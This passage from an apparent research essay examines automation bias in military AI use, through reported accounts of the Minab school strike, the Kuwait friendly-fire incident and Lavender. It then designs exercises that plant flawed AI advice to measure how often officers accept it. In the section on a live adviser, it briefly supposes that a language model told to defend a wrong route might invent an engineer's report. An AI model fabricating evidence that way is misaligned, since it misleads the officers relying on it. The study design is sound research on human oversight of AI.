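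**Out-of-date records are the best-supported cause.** The New York Times (2026) reported in March, based on the preliminary inquiry, that the Defense Intelligence Agency's database of possible targets still listed the building as military, and later accounts agree. An analyst questioned the entry as early as 2019, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). Another letter to the Pentagon (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) cites reports that the analyst's remark went into a tool that was not connected to the targeting database, and that staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. Both letters rely on press coverage, so they do not independently confirm those reports.

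**Officials disagree about whether reliance on AI contributed.** In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target lists. They thought AI probably would not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school.

By October a different account had emerged. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the internal review. They said that Maven had included the site in its recommendations for the first day, based on records that still labelled it as military, and that some Central Command staff had trusted the software's recommendations too much. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led the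 command, believes that a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that would not rule out overconfidence in Maven, since the person could have deferred to its recommendation.

These accounts are compatible. People could have left a wrong label in the database, Maven could have passed it on with a high priority, and officers could have accepted the result. To call this automation bias, we would need to know that the same officers would have checked the building more carefully if it had reached them on an ordinary list, and nobody has reported that. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list, in which case the strike might have happened without Maven.

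**Commanders may also have overridden a correct warning.** Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The warnings were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

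If this is right, officers followed a wrong recommendation and commanders overrode a correct warning about old data. The warning makes it harder to blame the strike on blind trust, because whoever overrode it knew of a reason for doubt. But the officers who accepted the recommendation may not have been the ones who overrode the warning, and may never have seen it.

The public does not know who approved the school as a target, or whether anyone checked the site against recent images beforehand. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts. The same confidence in Maven might not have led to harm if those specialists had been in place.

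Central Command may know much more. Investigators interviewed the people involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources say the command has let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned. The Defense Intelligence Agency would usually also have reviewed the intelligence in full, but nobody had ordered that review by early July. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years.

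### Three aircraft over Kuwait

On the second night of the war, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

The loss resembled the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and some commentators treated it as a repeat. Within days, New Lines Magazine published *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), which described a Kuwaiti Patriot as the generally accepted culprit. The article used the incident to warn about AI but acknowledged that the cause was unknown.

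The Wall Street Journal had already reported a different explanation. Three people familiar with the first reports said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* could not confirm the report, but said the damage to one aircraft fits an air-to-air missile. Air Data News noted that neither government had publicly confirmed which weapon was involved.

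If a fighter pilot fired, the incident should not be counted among Patriot incidents. The pilot may still have wrongly relied on, for example, a ground controller or an identification system, but no official has described what the pilot saw or heard. If a Patriot battery fired, we would need to know which mode it was in and how its software had classified the aircraft. Unlike in 2003, enemy aircraft were also in the air, so a Kuwaiti crew or pilot had more reason to expect one. For now, the incident shows how easily people blame a machine for an accident before they know which machine was involved.

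### The missing denominators

As with Patriot, the public does not know how many of Maven's recommendations were wrong or how often officers approved the wrong ones. Central Command has published only counts of targets hit.

If Maven's list for the first day included 100 buildings that had changed to civilian use, and officers removed all of them except the school, they accepted 1 per cent of the wrong recommendations. If the school was the only such building on the list, they accepted 100 per cent. In both cases, the public would have seen one destroyed school among about 1,000 targets.

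Claims of success have the same gap. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May about an AI tool that gives aircrew secret intelligence on Iranian threats in two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Conley said the command had data showing that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", but he did not give a number. To calculate one, analysts would have to estimate how many aircraft Iran would have shot down without the tool. Even a good estimate would not show how often crews turned away from a threat that did not exist, or flew into a real one because no alert came.

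Some mistakes are also much more visible than others. If officers had accepted an equally outdated recommendation that same morning, and a missile had hit a former barracks that had become an empty warehouse, their error would have been the same as at Minab. But no children would have died, and there would have been no UN mission and probably no inquiry. Mistakes caused by algorithm aversion are even harder to see. If an officer wrongly removes a real missile launcher from the target list and Iran later fires from it, most people will blame Iran for the launch. The public record therefore contains terrible commission errors, officials' general claims of success, and little else.

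The people who describe these events often have interests to protect. An official who blames an old database shields the software and the commanders who used it, while someone at the agency that owns the database has reason to blame the commanders. Anthropic was suing the administration in March over its treatment of the company, and both Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post. Cohen's sources say senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

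The anonymous accounts may still be true. Those about the outdated records agree with one another and with public satellite images. The claim about overconfidence in Maven is harder to check because it concerns what people were thinking. It also reached the public through a single investigation.

### Lavender and deference by order

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew from checking a sample that about one name in ten was wrong, and early in the war it allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

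The Israeli military denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

A later Washington Post investigation, from December 2024, put more weight on commanders' choices. Citing it in a footnote, Kahn and colleagues conclude that the early reports of approvals in seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

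When software scores each name by how confident it is, commanders must decide how high a score to require. In a hypothetical example, accepting only the highest scores might give them 400 names, 10 of them wrong, while a lower threshold might give them 1,000 names, 100 of them wrong. Officers who work through the longer list will approve more mistakes, even if they trust the software no more than before.

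The two accounts of Lavender point to different faults. If officers approved names with little checking because they assumed the machine was right, they showed automation bias. If commanders knew that one name in ten was wrong and accepted this, their trust was well calibrated, because the system was as accurate as they expected. Their fault, on this account, was tolerating too many mistaken killings. Training them to understand the software's limits would not help, because they already understood them.

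The same applies to an order to accept a machine's output. Suppose a headquarters tells Major Reed and Major Shaw to sign every convoy route as it comes out of the planning tool. Reed trusts the tool but likes to check, and Shaw doubts it, yet both will approve every wrong route. A researcher who saw only the approvals would conclude that both were extremely deferential to the tool, when they were deferring to the headquarters.

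Laboratory studies leave people free to reject the AI's advice, as the West Point cadets were, so they cannot show what happens when an order, or a workload that leaves no time for checking, removes that choice. If 10 officers have to clear 1,000 names in a ten-hour shift, they have six minutes per name, whether or not they trust the software.

An order to accept a machine's output can be reasonable, as it arguably was for Patriot crews facing ballistic missiles. Commanders can also withdraw an order in a day, while a habit of deference may take months of training to change. But when the machine is wrong, the order does harm everywhere at once, because even officers who would have caught the mistake have to accept it.

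If armies recorded how often each officer accepted the AI's recommendations, the rates would help to show whether officers were following an order or deferring out of habit. If they had been ordered to accept the recommendations, nearly every officer would accept nearly all of them, however busy they were. If they were deferring out of habit, some would check more than others, and most would probably check more when they had time.

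The accounts of Minab include both possibilities. Bloomberg's sources described staff who trusted Maven too much, which is a fault in individuals, though possibly a common one. Cohen's sources described senior commanders who set aside warnings to get targets ready in time, which may have left officers further down with little choice about the list they received. The investigators interviewed planners and commanders as well as the people who carried out the strike, so their report may show whether anyone who doubted the target was free to remove it.

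## Exercises that plant flawed advice

Exercise organisers can get the count that is missing for Maven by planting errors, which means deliberately inserting wrong recommendations to see whether people catch them. Medical researchers have tried this on working doctors, and their trials offer a model for a military version.

### Trials that planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o and the usual reference sources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other half got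 unaltered recommendations. A registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

Doctors offered unaltered AI recommendations averaged 90.5 per cent for their top diagnosis, and doctors offered flawed ones averaged 76.1 per cent. These averages include three cases in which both groups were offered unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group scored about 62 per cent on the three cases with planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the AI. The errors probably had a larger effect on them than the averages show, because the other participants never read the advice.

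The trial's scoring method is worth copying in military exercises. In Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's other registration, doctors had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose one, and propose up to three next steps. A commander could likewise name a preferred plan, the facts for and against it, and what the staff should find out next. Researchers could then distinguish commanders who noted a bad plan's weakness but approved it anyway from those who saw no weakness.

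Military researchers have also made advice unreliable on purpose, though mostly for people working alone at a console. In *Effects of unreliable automation and individual differences on supervisory control*, participants managed four simulated ground robots with help from a software agent, RoboLeader. The researchers set its reliability at 60 or 90 per cent and made it prone to either false alarms or misses. An exercise needs both kinds of mistake, because an officer who catches every false alarm may still assume there is no danger when the system gives no alert.

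In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley tested 17 active-duty military aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators did several flying-related tasks at once on a computer, with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Neither of the two trust questionnaires predicted how much they used the automation. They were more likely to follow its prompts when their mental workload was higher. But using it more also raised their scores, so discouraging reliance in general would have made them worse at the task.

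Captain Mark Daly found a similar effect of workload in his master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002). Daly varied trust and workload in a simulated command post where an enemy might have tampered with the information. People who trusted the automation more used it more, but the link was weaker under a heavy workload. Organisers should therefore plant similar errors in busy and quiet periods, since a trial held only in quiet periods may miss the conditions in which people stop acting on their doubts.

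These studies, like the West Point experiment, leave out the staff around a commander. Wilcox and Metcalf, who described the Army War College games, wrote in 2026 that the effect of generative AI on how people make decisions in the Army's planning events was "unexplored".

### The officer's own judgement

Suppose a brigade staff fights a ten-day simulated campaign with an AI planner. The planner routes fuel tankers over a bridge too weak for them, and the commander approves the route. The commander may have deferred to the software, or may have looked at the map and made the same mistake unaided. If officers write down their own choice before they see the advice, as the West Point cadets did, researchers can tell which happened.

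Physicians often make the same mistake as an AI without having seen its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which an AI suggested a diagnosis during each consultation, but only some of the physicians could see it. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent), and those who did not see it gave one in 19 of 47 (40 per cent). Without the second group, a researcher would have concluded that physicians accepted wrong advice 57 per cent of the time, but most of the physicians who gave a matching diagnosis might have done so anyway. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the advice misled only about a quarter of the physicians who would not have made the mistake on their own. The trial was too small to rule out chance as the reason for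 the difference.

Having officers record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice changes how they respond to it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research on laypeople and physicians, reports that both groups deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view. Staffs in war would usually see the recommendation first, since the tool is there to save them the work of finding an answer. An exercise that always had officers record their judgement first would therefore underestimate how much they defer in ordinary use.

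In a random half of the decisions, the organisers should ask staffs to record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. In the other half, they can estimate how often staffs would have made the same mistake without the advice by giving the same problem to staffs who have no AI adviser. Comparing the halves would also show whether requiring staffs to decide before they see the advice is worth the time it takes.

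### Choosing the mistakes

The doctors in Pakistan saw errors in half their cases, so anyone who noticed one had good reason to doubt the rest. Planted errors should be unannounced, and rare enough that officers do not start to expect them. At a rate of 5 per cent, eight errors require 160 recommendations, or 16 a day for ten days. Organisers need to plant errors because a good tool will often make none in a short session. They also have to check for the tool's own mistakes, or they will count an officer who spots one as rejecting good advice.

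The errors should also range from obvious to plausible. For the fuel tankers, the planner could propose three kinds of bad route:

- The route crosses a bridge that the whole staff watched the enemy destroy that morning.
- The route crosses a bridge that an engineer's report, in the shared message log, lists as destroyed.
- The route crosses a bridge that is still standing, but an annex to the engineer's report gives a weight limit lower than the weight of a loaded tanker.

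Officers who approve the first route are probably not reading the advice. Officers who catch the first two mistakes but miss the weight limit are checking the advice, though not closely enough for heavy vehicles. If the exercise included only one grade of error, the organisers could not tell these two groups apart, and would not know whether to teach officers to check the advice at all or to check it for different things.

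The staff must be able to find evidence of each planted error in the time available. Otherwise an officer who accepts the advice has done nothing wrong. One useful kind of evidence is a fact that is available to the staff but not to the software. Cummings and Guerlain give examples in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, drawn from the Navy's plans for a Tomahawk missile that a controller could redirect in flight. An intelligence agency might expect another target to appear soon, or one missile might be losing its communications link, and the software would recommend a missile without accounting for either.

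Researchers tested two paper versions of a display on 64 students, one showing only the data and the other adding suggested answers. The results suggested a risk of automation bias, and the design kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum.

Organisers can misjudge how hard an error is to find. In a field experiment reported in *Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2005), decision-makers worked with manipulated data, and even the best of them spotted only 25 per cent of it. Such a low rate could mean that people checked badly or that the evidence was too well hidden. Before the exercise, organisers could test each planted error on a separate panel of officers who are told that something is wrong and given plenty of time. They should drop any error that most of the panel cannot find.

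### Comparison groups

If staffs accept half of the AI's planted errors, the organisers cannot tell from that figure alone whether the AI is to blame. For comparison, they also need staffs with no adviser, staffs with a human adviser who makes the same mistakes, and staffs with an AI that has no planted errors.

The doctors' trial shows why it matters to include staffs with no AI adviser in an exercise. Its control group received correct advice in all six cases, while the other group received correct advice in three and flawed advice in three. If doctors without AI would have scored 62 per cent on the three cases with flawed advice, the errors did no harm, and the gap between the groups shows only how much correct advice helps. If they would have scored 80 per cent, the flawed advice lowered scores by 18 points. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so its results are consistent with both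 possibilities.

An exercise can test whether the problem is specific to AI by having a captain on the planning staff sign the same flawed route over the weak bridge. If commanders approve it as often as they do when software recommends it, the problem is how they check subordinates' work, and warnings about AI will not solve it. The captain's route has to match the software's in wording, timing and layout, because commanders may otherwise be responding to those differences.

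Staffs whose AI has no planted errors show how much the tool helps. Suppose that staffs choose a sound route 70 per cent of the time without an AI adviser, and that with one they do so 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 40 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, staffs using it would choose a sound route about 92 per cent of the time, despite accepting many of its mistakes. They would lose that advantage if the AI were wrong about 45 per cent of the time, which an enemy might be able to cause by corrupting its data.

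### Free play over several weeks

The enemy should be free to choose its own actions, because in a scripted exercise a staff that accepts bad advice may not face the consequences, just as Blue did not face the full consequences of its losses in Millennium Challenge. An enemy who reacts also produces the conflicting reports and interruptions that make the advice hard to check.

Free play can spoil a planted error. If the enemy moves away from a road that the planner wrongly recommended, the bad route becomes a good one. The organisers can avoid this by planting errors about things the enemy can't easily change, such as a truck's fuel consumption or the range of a missile. They should also judge each decision by the evidence the officers had at the time. If officers follow bad advice to send a convoy over a weak bridge, that still counts as an accepted error even if the convoy gets across by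 luck.

Exercises need to plant errors late as well as early, because participants may pay less attention to a tool that has been reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were about 80 per cent accurate when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent accurate when it was wrong.

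An exercise lasting days or weeks can build trust more naturally, through routine recommendations that turn out well. The organisers should leave the first day or two free of planted errors while officers learn the software. Bradford and Gellert recall an Army wargame whose players struggled as much with the mechanics of the game as with the new ideas it was meant to test. Officers who missed an error in that period might have done so only because they were still learning the software. After that, the organisers can spread errors of equal difficulty across the exercise, in a different order for each staff, and see whether officers accept more of them in the second week.

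After the last planted error, officers should explain a sample of their decisions. A log can record that a commander approved a bad route in eight seconds, but not that a general had ordered all routes out by noon. The interviewer should ask about good recommendations as well as bad ones, since officers would otherwise work out that every question points to a mistake. Interviews held earlier could change the results, because people who expect questions about each decision may start checking the advice more.

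Officers' explanations are weak evidence of whether the AI influenced them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot study with second-year medical students, found that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence by the AI. Researchers should therefore use interviews to learn about orders, deadlines and conversations, and use the logs to find out who read what.

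### What to measure

The two main measures are the share of wrong advice officers accept and the share of right advice they reject. An overall acceptance rate can mislead because it combines acceptance of right and wrong advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, for example, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases and accepted its answer in 395 (79 per cent).

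This is weak evidence of deference, because the final diagnosis was correct in 379 of the 395 disagreements in which clinicians accepted the AI's answer. They followed wrong advice only 16 times. In another 33 cases they rightly rejected the AI's answer, so the AI was wrong in at least 49 disagreements. Clinicians therefore accepted at most a third of the wrong advice that contradicted them and, by the same reasoning, rejected at most 16 per cent of the right advice.

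The clinicians also abandoned 33 correct diagnoses that the AI had agreed with. People evidently change correct answers for reasons other than the AI's advice, so researchers who attributed every change to that advice would overstate its influence.

Trust ratings cannot replace counts of how often people accept flawed advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

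Time spent checking is a third measure. The software can record how long a recommendation stayed open before approval and which source documents the officer consulted. If officers take about 40 seconds over good and bad recommendations alike, they probably aren't noticing anything odd about the bad ones. An officer may leave a recommendation open without reading it, so it helps to know whether they also opened the engineer's report. Researchers should also add up the time spent checking. Five minutes on each of 160 recommendations comes to more than 13 hours, which a staff might have spent better elsewhere.

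In a headquarters, the person who notices a mistake is often not the one who decides, as with the analyst who reportedly questioned the entry for the Minab school. An exercise can trace each objection from the person who first raised it. The figures below are invented.

| What happened to 100 wrong recommendations | Number | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the mistake | 45 | Better displays, or training in what to check |
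| Someone noticed and said nothing | 20 | Making it safer and easier to object |
| Someone objected, but the commander never heard | 10 | A direct route for objections |
| The commander heard the objection and approved anyway | 5 | Training for the commander |
| The commander heard the objection and rejected the advice | 20 | None needed |

This headquarters accepted 80 per cent of the wrong advice, but the commander heard an objection in only 25 cases and acted on it in 20 of them. A course for commanders on automation bias would address 5 of the 80 failures, those in which the commander heard an objection and did not act on it. To fill in such a table, the organisers need observers in the room, copies of the staff's messages and a record of the commander's approvals.

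### How many commanders

Researchers would need about 96 independent wrong recommendations to estimate the share that commanders accept, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. This figure (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1²) assumes that the true share is near a half, which requires the largest sample.

A commander's decisions on eight wrong recommendations are not independent, because a careful commander will tend to catch several and a hurried one will tend to miss several. The within-person correlation, *r*, measures this similarity. It is 0 if a commander's decisions resemble one another no more than they resemble other commanders' decisions, and 1 if each commander either catches every wrong recommendation or misses every one. The number of wrong recommendations needed for independent decisions has to be multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where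 *m* is the number given to each commander. With eight each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the researchers need about 230 wrong recommendations, or 29 commanders.

| Within-person correlation | Commanders needed with 4 errors each | With 8 errors each | With 16 errors each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 39 | 29 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 54 | 51 |

At a correlation of 0.2, doubling the errors per commander from 8 to 16 reduces the number of commanders needed by only five, and it requires either twice as many recommendations or a higher error rate. A trial would still need at least 20 commanders at that correlation, however many errors each one sees. Nobody knows the correlation for commanders, so a first trial should estimate it.

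By the same calculation, an acceptance rate based on the 22 doctors who each saw three planted errors would be accurate only to within about 14 percentage points. Qazi and colleagues still found a clear difference between their groups because it was large. In an exercise with eight planted errors per commander, researchers would need about 27 commanders in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50 to 30 per cent, and about 115 for the same chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent.

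No service will run 29 events on the scale of Millennium Challenge. A staff college could instead split a class into 30 small staffs that each fight the same campaign on computers. Having each staff work with both the AI and the human adviser would take fewer people than using separate groups. But a staff that has just caught a mistake by the AI may treat the human adviser differently, so the order has to vary from staff to staff.

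### An adviser that argues

In the simplest design, every officer reads the same fixed message containing the wrong advice. Officers can also question a real language model. An officer who doubts a planned route can ask why it uses a particular bridge, and the reply may be a confident justification or an admission that the bridge's weight limit rules it out. A trial with fixed messages could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much wrong advice officers would accept from a chatbot.

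Some evidence suggests that explanations increase deference to AI. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw the AI's explanation before making their own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that a language model's fluent, confident wording makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

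Organisers can plant an error in a live model by changing its data. This is better than telling the model to defend the wrong route whatever the officer says, because a model told to do that might invent an engineer's report, and the officer would no longer have sound evidence against the advice. If the model's list of bridges is a month out of date, it will recommend the weak bridge and give reasons that follow from the old list, much as Maven reportedly passed on an old label for the school. The current list stays in the staff's files, so an officer who asks where the information came from has a fair chance of discovering that the model's list is old.

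Each conversation with a live model will be different, so the organisers lose some control. They could give some staffs the fixed message and others the live model, with the same mistake in both. If commanders accept the flawed route 40 per cent of the time after reading the fixed message and 60 per cent after a discussion, the discussion is making their decisions worse. In that case the service might do better to teach officers to look up the source than to question the software.

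### Objections

Officers expect the enemy to deceive them in an exercise, but they don't expect their own software to. The researchers would also be studying people who cannot easily refuse a superior. US military researchers must follow Department of Defense rules on human subjects, and a review board approved the study by Ranes and colleagues before it began. A planted-error exercise that counts as research would need similar approval.

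Participants can consent to being misled without knowing the details in advance. The organisers can tell them that some equipment and information will be faulty, keep the timing and type of fault secret, and explain everything afterwards. Someone outside the chain of command should ask for consent. Officers who decline could do the same exercise, and the researchers would leave out their data.

The wording of a consent form can affect how participants respond to flawed advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified samples of dark and light cells with an AI's help. Some read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, others read the equivalent statement that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and a third group read nothing about its accuracy. In the first phase, their error rates when the AI's advice was wrong were 13, 20 and 29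 per cent respectively. Organisers should therefore give every group the same warning that the finished tool will carry.

Participants can also learn about the flawed advice from a study's public registration. *Trust or Verify?* kept the number of flawed cases in a hidden field, but the public entry said that some recommendations would be deliberately wrong. A doctor who looked up the trial could have known to expect them. To avoid this, a military service could file its full plan with the review board and publish it after the exercise.

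**Spoiled training.** Commanders who have waited a year for an exercise will not want to lose two days of it to a false report about a bridge. If the exercise uses real trucks, the control staff also has to stop a dangerous order before it reaches a driver. In a simulation, they can let the order go ahead, and they can choose errors that would lose a convoy but not the campaign. Eight errors in ten days is less than one a day, and staffs will also receive wrong reports in wartime. The errors would still take up some training time, and a unit about to deploy may have better uses for it.

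Officers who find planted errors may start to reject good advice. Biros and colleagues found that warnings combined with training at the moment of need helped people spot more manipulated data but also led them to raise more false alarms. Warnings alone also improved detection, while traditional classroom training had no effect. In the experiment with cells, by contrast, the information about accuracy did not seem to affect performance when the AI was right.

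An exercise can check for this harm by comparing how often officers reject good advice in the first and second weeks. In the debriefing, the organisers should say which errors they planted and how often the tool makes errors on its own. They should also warn officers not to assume that strange advice is always planted.

A mature tool may be wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, while the exercise makes it wrong once in 20. At the real rate, each commander would have to receive 8,000 recommendations to see eight errors. Frequent errors probably keep people more alert, so the exercise is likely to underestimate how much wrong advice they would accept from the mature tool. Organisers could test different staffs at error rates of 2, 5 and 10 per cent. If staffs accept more of the wrong advice as errors become rarer, they would probably accept even more at one in 1,000, though nobody could say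 how much more.

Few generals will volunteer for an exercise in which they might approve a strike on the wrong building in front of their staffs. They may say that experience protects them, and there is some evidence that it helps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But in the mammogram study, even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82 per cent to about 46 per cent when the AI was wrong. They did better than their junior colleagues, but the drop was still large enough to make experience a poor reason to exempt generals from the test.

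If only willing commanders take part, the results will have the same weakness as the surveys of volunteers. A service could reduce commanders' reluctance by treating the exercise as a test of the headquarters and its software, and keeping the scores out of personnel files. It could give each commander their own results in private and publish only the figure for all 29.

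## Carrying results from exercises to operations

Suppose a service runs an exercise in which 29 commanders each receive eight AI plans with planted errors over ten days. They reject 162 of the 232 plans, or 70 per cent. The service concludes that officers reject most bad AI plans, and wants to rely on this in a war. But the organisers chose the officers, the software, the errors and the conditions, and a war would change all of them at once.

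Whether results from exercises carry over to operations is a question of external validity, which Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) define in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* as whether a causal relationship holds over variations in people, treatments, outcomes and settings. They describe a Boston laboratory that reported in the late 1990s that a drug called Endostatin shrank tumours. Other respected researchers could not get the same result, even with drugs shipped from Boston. The original team had not known which details mattered, and the others succeeded only after visiting the laboratory to learn how to store and handle the drug, and where and how deep to inject it.

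In an exercise, developers may be on hand to answer questions, or the map data may arrive already cleaned, and the organisers may not realise how much this contributed to the 70 per cent.

### Four ways the claim could fail

Commanders in a war may be better or worse at catching mistakes than those in the exercise. Analysts can correct for differences in experience if the exercise included both experienced and inexperienced officers. Suppose half the commanders in the exercise were experienced and rejected 80 per cent of the bad plans, while the inexperienced half rejected 60 per cent. If the army expands quickly and four-fifths of its wartime commanders are inexperienced, analysts should expect commanders to reject about 64 per cent of bad plans. Analysts can't make this correction for reservists if no reservists took part. The correction also fails if the officers who volunteered for the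 exercise check plans more carefully than others with the same experience.

The treatment is the AI adviser and everything that comes with it, including its training course, its wording and the kinds of mistake it makes. In the invented figures below, officers spot each kind of mistake equally well with either tool, but the newer tool makes fewer mistakes.

| Kind of mistake | Share that officers reject | Mistakes per 1,000 plans, older tool | Mistakes per 1,000 plans, newer tool |
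|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 95 per cent | 10 | 0 |
| Visible in the message log | 75 per cent | 10 | 2 |
| Subtle | 40 per cent | 10 | 8 |
| All mistakes | | 30 | 10 |

Officers reject 70 per cent of the older tool's bad plans but only 47 per cent of the newer tool's, because most of the mistakes that remain are subtle. The claim that officers reject most bad plans is therefore false for the newer tool, but the service is better off because officers accept about five bad plans per 1,000 plans, compared with nine before.

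*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), an Army War College commentary, cites an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because failures keep people alert. In the example, officers who stopped checking the newer tool would accept ten bad plans in every 1,000, only one more than with the older tool. The argument is much stronger if the tool's error rate rises in war. If jamming or enemy deception tripled the newer tool's mistakes, officers who had stopped checking would accept 30 bad plans in every 1,000.

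In the exercise, a commander's rejection of a bad plan counts as a success. In a war, the result also depends on what the staff does instead. In the Air Force's third DASH trial, evaluators judged only about half of the plans that operators devised themselves to be viable. If that held here, then of 100 bad AI plans, commanders would accept 30 and reject 70, and the staff would replace those 70 with 35 sound plans and 35 bad ones. A late rejection may also count as a success in the exercise log, even though in a war the convoy would already have left.

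Officers in a war may be exhausted, under orders to approve plans quickly, or cut off from other units. If no staff in the exercise worked with jammed radios, analysts cannot reweight its results to allow for jamming. They have to reason from how the officers caught mistakes in the AI's plans. Officers who compared the plans with engineers' reports will catch far fewer mistakes once they lose contact with the engineers, but jamming may matter less for those who relied on their own knowledge of the ground. Observers should therefore record whether each commander caught a mistake and, if so, how.

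A service also changes the setting when it moves a tool from a trial to general use. Shadish and colleagues describe how Tennessee and California reduced class sizes statewide, partly because research had found benefits. The states then needed many new teachers during a national shortage, and some may have been less qualified than those in the experiment. More classes also met in trailers and run-down buildings. An army that gives an AI planner to every brigade could also run short of good instructors, and most of its officers would then learn the planner from someone who had only just learned it.

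### Direction and size

The claim that officers reject most bad plans depends on the size of the rejection rate, so it would be false in operations if the rate there fell below half. A claim about the direction of an effect is easier to carry over, for example, that officers reject more bad plans if they write down their own plan before they see the AI's.

Suppose rested staffs reject 80 per cent of bad plans when they follow this rule and 70 per cent when they don't, while exhausted staffs reject 60 per cent with the rule and 45 per cent without it. The rule helps both groups, but it helps exhausted staffs more. Without it, only the rested staffs reject most bad plans.

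What a service needs to know depends on the decision. If writing down a plan takes two minutes, knowing that it helps may be enough to justify requiring it. If it takes half an hour, the service needs to know how many bad plans it prevents. To drop a second officer's check on strikes, a service needs a good estimate of how often one officer alone catches mistakes.

To test the direction of the rule's effect, organisers can deliberately vary the conditions, with rested and exhausted staffs, quiet and busy periods, and obvious and subtle mistakes. If the rule helps in all of them, it will probably help in a war whose conditions fall between these extremes. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, call agreement on direction alone sign-congruence. Shadish and colleagues warn that extrapolating beyond the conditions in a study is much harder than interpolating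 between them. This limits what exercises can show about a long war, because organisers can keep officers awake for two nights but can't put them through three months of bombardment.

Even the direction of an effect can change between settings. In the Georgia Tech studies, a robot's earlier failure made many people unwilling to follow it in an emergency shown on a screen, but not in one with real smoke.

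### A campaign of experiments

The campaign of experiments that Kass recommends combines four methods with different weaknesses. The table applies them to the question of bad AI plans.

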